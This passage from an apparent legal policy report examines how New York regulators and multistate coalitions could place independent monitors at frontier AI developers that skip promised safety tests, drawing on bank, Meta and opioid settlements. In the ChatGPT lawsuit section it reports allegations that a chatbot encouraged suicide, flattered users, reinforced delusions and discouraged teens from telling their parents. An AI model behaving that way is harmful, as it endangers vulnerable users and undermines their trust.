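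The attorney general could also count skipping the test, skipping the committee review, and publishing a report that left them out as separate acts. Or she could argue that the company carried on an illegal act for as long as it sold the untested model. This second argument is less certain because the framework promised a test *before* release, so the breach was arguably complete on 1 March 2028.

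The company's best argument is that courts have used section 63(12) mainly against patterns of misconduct. The Trump Organization, for example, misstated asset values every year from 2014 to 2021. In 1980 a trial judge, Greenfield, contrasted "more than an isolated act" of misleading advertising with a persistent pattern of fraud when explaining why the attorney general could use the statute. But a court must follow the statute's definitions rather than Greenfield's description, so the attorney general would probably win this point. Even so, a judge who thought the company had made one bad decision might well refuse a severe remedy.

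A fraud claim would make repetition easier to prove, because the framework on the company's website made the same promise to every New York customer. The state could argue, as in California, that managers made that promise misleading when they decided to launch without the test. The attorney general would have to show that the promise could mislead people about something they cared about, but not that the managers wanted to deceive anyone or that any customer had read the framework.

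### Whether the RAISE Act displaces section 63(12)

A developer would argue that the RAISE Act's penalties are the only remedy for violating it. It could point out that legislators removed injunctions from the final act, and it could also compare the act with other New York laws. One article of the General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate, expressly provides that repeated violations count as persistent fraud or illegality under section 63(12), and also sets its own $500 penalty. The state's arts law has a similar clause, published by the New York State Senate as *Enjoining violations*. The RAISE Act has no such clause, so perhaps legislators did not want repeated violations of it to count under section 63(12).

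The Trump case makes that argument hard to sustain. The attorney general based most of her claims on the Penal Law, and the judges who upheld them did not require a clause in the Penal Law linking it to section 63(12). Such clauses in other statutes are still useful because they settle in advance that repeated violations are enough. Greenfield also held that the attorney general could seek an injunction, restitution and damages under section 63(12) even though a $500 penalty was available elsewhere.

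The RAISE Act also preserves remedies under other laws, and the attorney general enforces both the Act and section 63(12). A developer therefore could not object that the wrong official was suing, as it might if a California district attorney sued. The Act's penalties probably do not displace section 63(12), though no court has considered the question.

### Whether anyone in New York must be harmed

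Section 63(12) does not require an injury. Moulton praised the statute for letting the attorney general act "before a potential catastrophe occurs", and he upheld the finding of fraud even though the banks had not complained. The attorney general must show some connection to the public interest, which a law meant to prevent mass casualties should provide.

There must also be business activity in New York. The company sold the model to New York customers and has an office in the state. The act's duties apply to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so the violation is releasing the model there without the promised test. The company would point out that its managers made the decision in San Francisco, where the test should have taken place, but the location of the decision does not matter.

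An order appointing a monitor would have effects outside New York, because a developer normally tests a model once for all its customers and the monitor would be checking those same tests.

### Whether a judge would appoint the monitor

If the attorney general won all these points, she would still have to persuade a judge that a monitor was needed. A New York court can issue a permanent injunction if, considering all the circumstances, it finds a reasonable likelihood that the violation will continue. A judge would probably look at the same factors as the courts in the Trump and NRA cases.

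| | Trump Organization | NRA | Skipped-test company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the misconduct | Eight years of false statements | Years of misspending | One launch |
| Leadership at the time of the ruling | The same family, which denied wrongdoing | A new chief executive | Perhaps the same managers |
| Internal controls | Inadequate, according to the monitor | Under reform | A safety committee that managers bypassed |
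| Earlier violations | Several, including tax fraud convictions | Not the main issue | None |
| Outsider ordered | Monitor and compliance director | Compliance consultant | Probably a consultant, or nobody |

The company looks more like the NRA than the Trump Organization, even though its managers knew what they were doing. A judge could order it to run every promised test before release and to hire a court-approved expert to check its launch procedure. This would cost less than a monitor, and fewer people would see dangerous test results. If the company skipped a second test, or its internal messages showed that managers routinely ignored the safety committee, it would look much more like the Trump Organization.

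Seeking money instead would not be easy, because after the 2025 ruling the state would have to show which profits came from skipping the test rather than from the model's quality or the company's reputation. For a launch brought forward by three weeks, those profits might be a few million dollars, and the two sides would argue over the calculation.

The attorney general might have a better chance of getting a monitor early in the case. If the company refused to hand over its testing records and was about to release another model, she could ask for a temporary monitor to check that staff ran the promised tests. The order would resemble the one from November 2022, which first assigned the monitor to watch for a specific kind of transaction. She would have to show that she was likely to win, and the company's own framework and test records might be enough to show it.

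### What the 2025 consumer law adds

New York's main consumer protection statute, section 349 of the General Business Law, used to ban only deceptive business practices. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, extended the ban to unfair and abusive practices. Only the attorney general can enforce the new prohibitions, but consumers can still sue over deception.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. It is abusive if, for example, it takes unreasonable advantage of people's failure to understand a product's material risks. Both definitions closely follow federal law.

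The amendment would help the attorney general only modestly in the skipped-test case. Unfairness is hard to prove because it requires a likely injury, and nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. Abusiveness fits better, since customers could not have known that staff had skipped a safety test. But the attorney general could already have sued for deception under section 349, and the broken promise makes that the simplest claim.

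The new wording would matter more against a developer that had promised very little. If a company with a vague framework released a model that it knew could help people make weapons, it might not have made a false statement or breached its framework, but the attorney general could still argue that the release was unfair. Section 349 also lets her seek an injunction against unlawful practices without showing a pattern. The section does not mention monitors, so she would again depend on the judge's general power over injunctions for one.

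### Monitors by agreement

New York's attorney general has also obtained monitors by settling. Her office sued Centers Health Care, a nursing home company, in 2023, alleging that its owners had diverted public money while residents suffered from neglect. In November 2024 the company agreed to pay $45 million and accept two monitors, one for residents' care and one for its finances. A similar split could suit an AI developer, because someone who can judge a test of a model's biological weapons risk is unlikely to be the best person to investigate whether managers overrode a committee.

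The attorney general can settle with a company without suing it first. Section 63(15) of the Executive Law allows her to accept an assurance of discontinuance whenever she could have brought a civil case to enforce a state law. Apart from allowing the company to pay the costs of the investigation, the section does not list the terms an assurance may contain, so a company can agree to a monitor. In 2014 the department store Barneys settled an investigation into racial profiling of shoppers with an assurance that required an independent anti-profiling consultant.

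For a breach of the RAISE Act, an assurance avoids most of the legal uncertainty. Because the attorney general can already sue for the act's penalties, she can accept an assurance even if a court would have rejected her arguments about section 63(12). The company would avoid a trial and could negotiate who the monitor would be, what the monitor could see and when the monitoring would end.

The attorney general would give up some power in return. If the company later denied the monitor access, she would have to file a lawsuit instead of going straight to a judge for contempt penalties, and the monitor might have no access for months during the case. An attorney general who expected resistance would do better to insist on a consent judgment.

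## Monitors in New York Department of Financial Services consent orders

Since 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has used settlements to place monitors at banks and cryptocurrency companies without going to court. Those companies needed the department's permission to do business in the state. Frontier developers do not need that permission, so the department's new AI office, DIGIT, would have much less leverage.

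### How the department obtains a monitor

The department's staff usually begin by examining a licensed company and finding weaknesses in its controls. The department then opens an enforcement investigation. The New York State Senate's *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records* (2014), a section of the Financial Services Law, lets the department question people under oath and demand any records it considers relevant.

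A company negotiating a consent order knows what DFS could do instead of settling. The superintendent, who heads the department, can order a licensed company to explain an apparent violation or stop an unsafe practice, impose a penalty after a hearing, or revoke the licence. The superintendent can also suspend a foreign bank's activities for up to 90 days without a hearing if there are grounds for revocation and the public or depositors need protection. FindLaw's *Revocation of authorization certificate or license or suspension of activities* reproduces the Banking Law section that grants this power.

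If the company settles, the consent order sets out the monitor's job. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025) with Block, the payments company that runs Cash App, is a good guide to the usual terms:

- **Selection and pay:** DFS chooses the monitor and Block hires it. The order sets no limit on fees.
- **Term:** 12 months, which DFS can extend at its sole discretion.
- **Scope:** the violations described in the order, and whether Block's current controls work.
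- **Access:** all company data and transactions since 1 January 2021, as the monitor thinks necessary.
- **Reporting:** to DFS. The order does not require anyone to publish the reports.

The order cites sections 39 and 44 of the Banking Law, which cover the superintendent's orders and penalties. Block agreed that no court could review the order. If DFS believes Block has materially breached it, Block has ten days to show otherwise, and failing to do so is presumptive evidence of a breach. DFS can then use all its powers under the banking and financial services laws, so a company that obstructs its monitor could lose its licence.

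### Standard Chartered, 2012 to 2019

In August 2012, DFS accused Standard Chartered, a London bank, of hiding about 60,000 payments for Iranian clients from US regulators. The bank's New York branch cleared about $190 billion in dollar payments a day. DFS's *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012), issued on 6 August without the bank's agreement, gave the bank nine days to show why it should keep its licence and why DFS should not suspend its dollar clearing in the meantime. The order also required the bank to accept and pay for an on-site monitor immediately.

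DFS cited three provisions as authority for the monitor. One of them, section 39(5) of the Banking Law, lets the superintendent tell a company how to keep its books, but it does not mention monitors. A court might have found that too narrow a basis for imposing a monitor on a bank, but the bank never asked a court to decide.

Standard Chartered had publicly said that less than $14 million of the payments broke US law, according to Mondaq's *Standard Chartered Bank settles sanctions allegations with New York regulators*. But it settled on 14 August, the day before the hearing, and agreed that the conduct involved at least $250 billion. Under the terms announced in Lawsky's (2012) *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered*, the bank would pay a $340 million penalty and accept DFS examiners on site and, for at least two years, a monitor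 reporting directly to the department. A formal consent order followed in September.

The monitor was Ellen Zimiles of the consulting firm Navigant, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Standard Charter to Pay $300 Million to Settle Charges Triggered by Monitor*. The bank had a rulebook describing how its software picked out suspicious payments. The monitor tested the software against historical data and found that most of the software's rules did not match the rulebook, and some contained errors. The software had missed a significant number of potentially high-risk payments, and the bank had not noticed because it had tested the software too little. A monitor at an AI developer could similarly compare the developer's published framework with its test logs.

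The failures led to a second consent order (NYDFS, 2014), which imposed a $300 million penalty and two more years of monitoring. The bank also had to stop clearing dollars for some high-risk clients in Hong Kong, and it could not open dollar accounts for new customers without the department's approval. These restrictions would last until the software met a standard the monitor approved, which gave the bank a commercial reason to satisfy her. Fortune's *Lawsky puts the shackles on Standard Chartered after repeat offense* (2014) reported that the bank kept its licence.

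A 2016 order extended the monitoring again. It was due to end on 31 December 2018, more than six years after the first consent order, and a consultant chosen by DFS was to start the next day, according to *Monitoring for Standard Chartered ends in New York* (Hamblin, 2018).

Even so, the monitoring did not prevent every violation. NYDFS's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019) imposed another $180 million penalty for nearly 15,000 illegal payments for Iranian parties between 2008 and 2014, bringing the total to $820 million. Several dozen illegal payments went through the New York branch as late as 2014, when the monitor was already at work. The customers had sent their instructions to the Dubai branch by fax or through online banking, but the monitor's job centred on the New York branch's controls. According to the order, the department's own investigation found these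 payments. At an AI developer, a monitor assigned only to biological weapons tests could similarly miss a skipped cybersecurity test.

### Coinbase and Block

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, accepted a monitor before DFS had imposed any penalty. A 2020 examination found weak controls against money laundering, and the company hired a consultant to help fix them. DFS was dissatisfied with the progress and opened an investigation, then obtained the monitor in early 2022 through a memorandum of understanding. Compliance Chief 360's *Coinbase Settles with NYDFS for $100M for ‘Significant’ Compliance Failures* quotes DFS calling this an "extraordinary step".

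The January 2023 consent order required Coinbase to pay a $50 million penalty, spend another $50 million on compliance and keep the monitor for 12 more months. Willkie (2023) notes that DFS, when setting the penalty, gave Coinbase credit for being willing to sign the memorandum and engage a monitor. Despite the early monitor, Coinbase failed to tell DFS promptly while the memorandum was in force that contractors had reviewed suspicious-activity alerts badly, according to McDermott's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Deficiencies*.

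Coinbase was also late to report a 2021 security incident in which thieves tricked about 6,000 customers into giving up access to their accounts. It should have told DFS within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI incidents, but took five months, according to White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*.

DFS took the more usual route with Block, carrying out two full examinations, one for each of the company's New York licences, before it opened an enforcement investigation. It found that Block's backlog of unreviewed alerts had grown from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. A Russian criminal network of about 25 to 30 people had also opened 8,359 Cash App accounts.

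Block agreed in April 2025 to pay $40 million and accept a monitor. The penalty was about 0.18% of its 2023 revenue of $21.9 billion, so losing its licences was probably a greater threat to Block than the fine. The monitor's initial term ended in April 2026, unless DFS extended it.

### What happened when a consultant was not independent

In 2004, Standard Chartered agreed with the department's predecessor and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to hire an independent consultant to look for suspicious past transactions, and it chose Deloitte. According to the department's August 2012 order, Deloitte gave the bank confidential reports on two other banks under investigation and then, at Standard Chartered's request, deleted from its draft report a reference to payments that could have exposed the Iranian business. A Deloitte partner explained in an email that the material was "too politically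 sensitive" for both Standard Chartered and Deloitte, and called the new draft "the watered-down version". The regulators lifted the agreement in 2007, partly because of Deloitte's report.

In June 2013, Deloitte's financial advisory business settled with DFS, paying $10 million and agreeing for a year to take no new consulting work at companies the department regulated. DFS concluded that Deloitte had not been independent enough, but not that it had knowingly helped the bank hide illegal payments. In August 2014, a unit of PricewaterhouseCoopers paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension for removing warnings from a report on Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ under pressure from the bank.

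The Deloitte settlement included rules that DFS wanted other consultants to follow. The consultant and the bank had to disclose any work the consultant had done for the bank in the previous three years, and their contract had to state that the conclusions were the consultant's own. The consultant also had to keep in regular contact with DFS without the bank present, and its final report had to list the bank staff who had seen the findings in advance. Illinois's audit law has no equivalent of the last two rules, so a developer there could press an auditor to soften a draft without the state finding out.

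Neither consulting firm needed a DFS licence for this work, but the department could still pressure them because it controlled their access to the banks that hired them.

### Whether DIGIT could do the same

DFS has much narrower enforcement power over AI developers than over banks, though two law firms have described its authority over developers in broad terms. Alston & Bird wrote in January 2026 that DFS now has "direct regulatory authority to oversee large AI developers", and Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the final act gives it "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority".

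The main difference is the licence. Section 39 of the Banking Law, in the New York State Senate's *Orders of superintendent* (2025), lists the kinds of company that the superintendent can issue orders to. The list includes banks, money transmitters and even some businesses that only register with DFS, such as mortgage brokers. It does not include AI developers, and the RAISE Act does not add them, even though they register under it. Legislators could add large frontier developers with a short amendment. In 2025 they added lenders that offer "buy now, pay later" credit, a change that takes effect once DFS has issued the necessary rules.

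The department's general powers probably don't cover AI developers. The Financial Services Law applies to people who need authorization under the banking or insurance law, or whom the superintendent regulates "pursuant to this chapter", according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014). But the RAISE Act is in a different body of law, as the title of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows.

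The general penalties would not help much even if they applied. The New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2014) allows up to $5,000 for each intentional fraud involving financial products or their providers, and up to $1,000 for most other violations of the Financial Services Law. The New York State Senate's *Unlicensed activities prohibited* (2025) separately penalizes unlicensed activity, but only where the banking or financial services law requires a licence or other authorization.

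DIGIT's own penalty for registration failures, $1,000 a day, is far too small to substitute for the sums in the banking cases. At that rate, a developer would take about 931 years to owe the $340 million that Standard Chartered paid in 2012 ($340 million ÷ $1,000 ÷ 365).

The department might have more success demanding documents. Its subpoena power covers any "hearing or investigation", and the section granting it does not mention licences. *In re Girardon* (Church, 1947) cited an earlier ruling that the state's banking superintendent could question unlicensed people under subpoena, but the superintendent in *Girardon* was looking for violations of the Banking Law. If DIGIT held a hearing on a missing registration statement, it would have a reasonable argument for subpoenaing ownership records. A subpoena for records of biological weapons tests would be harder to defend, because only the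 attorney general can seek a penalty for skipping those tests.

That division of powers also makes a settlement with DFS less attractive. In return for Block accepting a monitor, DFS promised to take no further action over the violations in the order as long as Block complied. The order expressly left other agencies free to act. A developer that settled only with DIGIT could still face a lawsuit from the attorney general over the same skipped test, so it would probably refuse to sign unless the attorney general signed too.

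DIGIT has some advantages because the department already knows how to select a monitor, define the work and stop a company from influencing the findings. The department would need new experts to judge a model's tests, but much of a monitor's contract could stay the same.

A rule could also help by requiring developers to list the tests they had promised and the dates staff ran them, which would reveal breaches sooner. It would give DIGIT less to trade for a monitor in a negotiation, because it would apply to every large developer and DIGIT could hardly offer to drop it for one.

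A public dispute might worry a developer more than any penalty. DIGIT could compare a company's framework with its transparency report and publish the result, since both documents are already public. Business customers would notice if a state regulator announced that a company had skipped a biological weapons test. Standard Chartered's quick settlement is only weak evidence that publicity alone would work, because the bank also faced an imminent hearing over its licence.

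DFS might also put pressure on a developer through its customers, much as it did with the consulting firms. Banks and insurers use AI models, and DFS already requires them to manage the cybersecurity risks of their suppliers. It could ask how they had checked a developer that broke its safety promises. This would be legitimate if the broken promise affected the security of the bank's own systems, but skipping a biological weapons test probably would not affect them. DFS would also have to be careful after *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court allowed the NRA to pursue its claim that a former DFS superintendent had illegally pressured insurers to cut ties with it because of its political views.

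### Developers with a financial licence

DFS licenses affiliates of some frontier developers. Google and Meta, for example, have payments subsidiaries that have held New York money transmitter licences. Section 39 lets the superintendent demand an explanation when a licensed money transmitter appears to have violated "any law or regulation", a phrase broad enough to include the RAISE Act.

That would help only if the licensed company had committed the violation. A payments subsidiary does not normally train frontier models, and the superintendent's power to stop unsafe practices applies to the licensed company's own business. If the subsidiary used the group's new model to screen payments for fraud, DFS could ask how the subsidiary had checked the model. A monitor appointed after that inquiry would work in the payments business rather than the AI laboratory.

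The superintendent could argue that a parent company's broken safety promises make the group's fitness to hold a licence doubtful. The 2012 order against Standard Chartered relied partly on the bank's "character, credibility and fitness", but that bank had deceived the department about its licensed business. A court would probably be suspicious if DFS threatened a payments licence over an AI model's biological weapons test. The group might also give up its payments business in New York rather than accept a monitor in its laboratory.

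The department's position would be stronger if the AI developer held the licence directly. This could happen if a developer let its AI agents hold and send customers' money without using a separate company, though the developer's lawyers would have an obvious reason to set one up.

### An illustrative order for the skipped test

The outline below illustrates a first consent order for the hypothetical company that released a model on 1 March 2028 without running the biological weapons test it had promised. Nobody has proposed these terms. They follow the Block order where possible and depart from it where an AI developer differs from a licensed company.

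| Subject | Illustrative term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The company, DFS and the attorney general | The attorney general controls the penalty claim |
| Facts | The company admits that it ran no test and held no committee review before release | Prevents a later dispute about what happened |
| Payment | $1 million | The RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation |
| Immediate correction | Run the test within 21 days and give the committee the result; suspend New York access until then | The test takes three weeks |
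| Monitor's selection | DFS chooses from three candidates proposed by the company; none has worked for it in the past three years | A compromise between the department's usual control and a developer's concern for its secrets |
| Term | 12 months or the next two frontier model releases, whichever is longer, up to 24 months | A monitor needs launches to check |
| Scope | Whether staff run every test the framework promises, and whether the committee reviews the results | Broader than the skipped test, but excludes research plans and model design |
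| Access | Test logs, launch approvals and relevant staff, from 1 January 2027; the monitor reads weapons results on site | Covers conduct since the act took effect |
| Pay | The company pays, under a budget approved by DFS | Limits cost without letting the company starve the work of money |
| Reporting | To DFS and the attorney general, with a copy to the company; a warning within 24 hours if a launch is about to go ahead without a promised test | A yearly report would arrive too late |
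| Independence | Each report lists company staff who saw a draft and any changes they requested | Adapts a rule from the Deloitte settlement |
| Breach | Ten days to respond, then an agreed payment of $100,000 a day; the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the order | DFS has no licence to threaten |
| Release | No further New York action over this launch if the company complies | Gives the company a reason to sign, but does not bind California or Illinois |

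The attorney general could make her part of the agreement an assurance of discontinuance. The breach term would matter most in practice. In the Block order, a breach lets DFS use its banking powers, but copying that clause into an AI developer's order would give the state almost no remedy. The agreed daily payment would have to replace those powers, and a court might refuse to enforce the payment if the amount looked like a punishment out of proportion to the breach.

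The company would probably start by offering less than a monitor, such as a sworn statement from an executive before each launch. It has no earlier violations, and a judge might well decline to order a monitor on these facts. DIGIT would therefore need the attorney general to be ready to sue, and its best chance of getting a monitor would be if investigators found evidence of other skipped tests before the negotiations ended.

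## Settlements and lawsuits by several states

Attorneys general from different states often investigate a company together and settle with it on shared terms, which can include a monitor that no statute requires. In August 2026, Meta, which also trains frontier AI models, agreed to pay 47 states up to about $17 billion and to let an outside auditor check how it protects teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. Several states are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT under similar consumer protection laws.

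### How a joint case works

A joint investigation usually begins when a few attorneys general notice the same problem and invite others to share the work. They sign a confidentiality agreement so they can exchange documents, and a handful of lead states form an executive committee. The committee's lawyers demand records, question witnesses and negotiate on behalf of the group. Small states benefit from an investigation they could not afford on their own, and the company deals with one team instead of each state separately.

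When the committee and the company agree on terms, each state decides whether to sign. Each state that signs typically files a short complaint and a consent judgment in its own courts. The judgments have nearly the same wording, but each rests on that state's own consumer protection law, and a local judge can enforce the judgment. States sometimes file together in federal court instead, as many did against Meta.

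The Meta case began in May 2021, when 44 attorneys general sent the company a letter urging it to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. A trial of four states' claims opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled in its second week, more than five years after the letter.

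*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties, but not Texas, Florida or New Mexico. *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani) reports 48 states and a total of up to $18 billion, and names only Florida and New Mexico as outside the deal.

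### Why companies accept monitors

When a company agrees to a monitor, as Sutter Health did, the judge does not have to decide whether a statute would allow one over the company's objection. The US Supreme Court held in 1986, in a case about promotions in Cleveland's fire department, that a federal consent decree may go further than what the judge could have ordered after a trial. State judges generally take a similar view.

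A company usually agrees to settle mainly because of how much it could lose at trial. The four states in the Oakland trial were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the settlement for the whole coalition at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what those four states alone had sought.

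A joint settlement also ends many cases at once and gives the company one set of rules. States that no longer trust the company's word may accept milder terms if the settlement includes a monitor. Without one, they might insist on a larger payment or a ban on a product feature.

Meta also obtained terms that depend on what its competitors do. Teenagers have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. If other social media platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the overnight block grows from six hours to nine. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, saying the protections would be truly effective only if they did. An AI developer worried about losing customers to rivals might agree to stricter testing that takes effect only if those rivals accept similar terms.

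### Four settlements with outside checks

| | Mortgage banks, 2012 | Opioid distributors, 2022 | Marriott, 2024 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 49 | At least 46 | 49 | 47 |
| Money | About $25 billion, mostly relief for homeowners | Up to $21 billion over 18 years | $52 million | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion |
| Outsider | Monitor, for three and a half years | Monitor, for five years | Assessor, every two years for 20 years | Auditor, for five years |
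| What the outsider checks | How banks handle home loans | Whether distributors stop suspicious pharmacy orders | The information security programme | Protections for teenagers |

The National Mortgage Settlement had the most precise tests. Five large banks accepted 304 standards for handling home loans. The monitor, former North Carolina banking commissioner Joseph Smith, used 29 metrics to measure their compliance. For many metrics, a team inside the bank counted the errors in a sample of loans, and the bank usually failed if its error rate exceeded 5%. Accountants working for Smith then rechecked the results.

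A bank that failed a metric had to carry out a corrective plan. It faced a penalty only if it failed again. The penalty was normally up to $1 million, or up to $5 million for some repeated and widespread failures. Smith found failures and required plans to correct them. But homeowners still complained about problems that the metrics did not measure well, such as delays in changing the terms of a loan, so in 2013 he negotiated four more metrics.

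The three opioid distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, also had to fund a clearinghouse that combines their sales data. A pharmacy could previously hide the size of its purchases by splitting them among the three. The assessor in the Marriott settlement, which followed data breaches, has a narrower job than a monitor because nobody watches the company between assessments.

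Meta's "independent auditor" is a monitor in the sense used here. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor can see relevant company data, systems and records, except legally privileged material, and can speak to staff. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, and the public receives summaries. Minnesota's attorney general says that the auditor and the states will assess whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work. Illinois's annual AI audits, by contrast, will check only compliance.

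### New Mexico's trial against Meta

New Mexico filed its own lawsuit against Meta in December 2023 and took the case to judgment. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes two trials. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided whether the platforms were a public nuisance and what to do about it.

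The jury had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum for each:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

On 6 August 2026, Biedscheid found a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people's mental health problems. He could find no New Mexico case that had created such a fund, so he relied partly on the ruling in California's lead-paint case. To support his power to order changes, he cited a 1974 decision that upheld an order requiring the city of Hobbs to install new water lines and improve its sewage treatment. He also quoted a New Mexico Supreme Court passage saying that equitable remedies have "no limit to their variety and application".

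*New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (KANW, 2026) reports that the state had asked for an independent monitor. Judge Biedscheid provided for written reports twice a year on the fund's progress, according to News From The States. The New Mexico Department of Justice describes the result as five years of "supervised reform". *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the court will supervise the changes but does not mention a monitor. The case is therefore better precedent for detailed safety orders than for placing a monitor inside an unwilling company.

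The safety orders include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots. The judge had heard evidence that adults and adolescents could misuse those chatbots for sexualized conversations. Meta argued that section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, barred the nuisance claim. The judge rejected this argument because he saw the claim as being about how Meta had designed its platforms rather than other people's posts.

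Biedscheid held Meta liable even though other platforms contributed to the same harm. But he declined to restrict features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, because rivals also used them and a limit on Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI, which complains that California has singled it out, could use the same reasoning to argue for a narrower order.

The judge also shortened New Mexico's proposed 15-year programme because it would have paid for treating harms that did not yet exist. A state seeking an order against catastrophic AI risk would face a similar difficulty because it would be asking a judge to prevent an event that has never happened. New Mexico, by contrast, could present data on depression, suicide and sexual exploitation.

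New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the August settlement weaker than what his state had won, according to Fortune (2026). Florida's attorney general stayed out because the deal was not tough enough, Ortutay and colleagues report. The amounts support Torrez's view, since New Mexico's judgment comes to $942 million, while California, with about 18 times as many people, expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion from the settlement. However, the settlement looks stricter on screen time, because two hours a day is about 60 hours a month. Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico ruling, but it cannot easily get out of settlement terms it accepted.

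### The suits over ChatGPT

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. *Complaint* (2026), filed by the Florida Attorney General's Office in Highlands County on 1 June, alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it knew of the dangers. The state claims that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and made children dependent on it. The state is suing under its deceptive practices law and for public nuisance, and it seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable.

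Florida's complaint against OpenAI expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. Meta temporarily moved New Mexico's case against it to federal court by arguing that the case raised a question of federal law.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or the authorities.

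The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders, and wants to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

The states filed on the same day, which suggests that they coordinated, but they have not formed a coalition like the one against Meta. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws, have Democratic ones. The Meta settlement shows that the two parties can work together on children's safety. The eight states could still negotiate jointly with OpenAI and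 invite other states to sign.

The suits are mainly about conversations with ChatGPT, but Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that states are also complaining about AI that hacks. That part of the litigation is closer to California's separate case over the July break-in.

None of the suits had led to a publicly reported settlement by early December 2026. A smaller case suggests what one might contain. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarizing patients' records, over the company's claims about how rarely the software made serious errors. Pieces agreed to explain its accuracy figures and warn customers about known risks, but it did not have to accept a monitor. The case showed that a state could use ordinary consumer law against a company's published claims about its AI's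 safety.

### Joint letters to AI companies

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned leading AI companies that they would be held responsible if they knowingly let their chatbots harm children. That December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions.

In the December letter, the attorneys general asked for independent third-party auditors to look for flattering and delusional responses, test systems before release, and publish their findings without the company's approval. The freedom to publish would give these auditors more independence than Illinois's auditors have. But the audits would examine harm to users, not whether a developer had followed its plans for preventing catastrophes.

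A company can ignore such a letter without breaking the law. But a company that has been warned will struggle to claim later that it did not know about the problem, and some state laws impose higher penalties for knowing or wilful violations. The 2021 letter to Facebook was not binding either, but many of the states that sent it later sued and now have an auditor.

### What a joint settlement could do at a frontier developer

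A settlement of the ChatGPT suits could require OpenAI to accept an outside monitor without addressing catastrophic risk. The monitor would probably check how the company estimates users' ages, responds to suicidal users and handles medical questions. A developer could do all of this well and still release a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. Meta is already in a similar position, since its auditor has broad access but the announced terms are about teenagers and social media.

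Deception law could widen the monitor's job. The Meta settlement also bars the company from making misleading statements about its safety features. A similar clause for an AI developer could cover statements about safety testing, including those in its published framework. The monitor would then have a reason to compare the framework with the test records, even in a state without a frontier AI law. As with other deception claims, a developer might respond by promising less.

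The company in the skipped-test example made the same promise to customers in every state, so any attorney general could try to sue it for deception. The penalties could be much larger than under the frontier acts. If a New Mexico jury found that 10,000 people had used the model because of the promise, the maximum would be $50 million (10,000 × $5,000), compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. But few customers choose a model because of its biological weapons test, so a jury might find hardly any who did. Many states' consumer laws also protect mainly people who buy for personal use, which would exclude the company's business customers.

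Because nobody was hurt, most attorneys general would probably not spend staff time on the case. California, New York and Illinois have a better reason to act, because the company also broke their frontier acts. The three could form their own group, demand the testing records together and offer the company a joint settlement with one monitor instead of pursuing three separate disputes. Other states could join on the deception claim, which would increase the pressure to settle.

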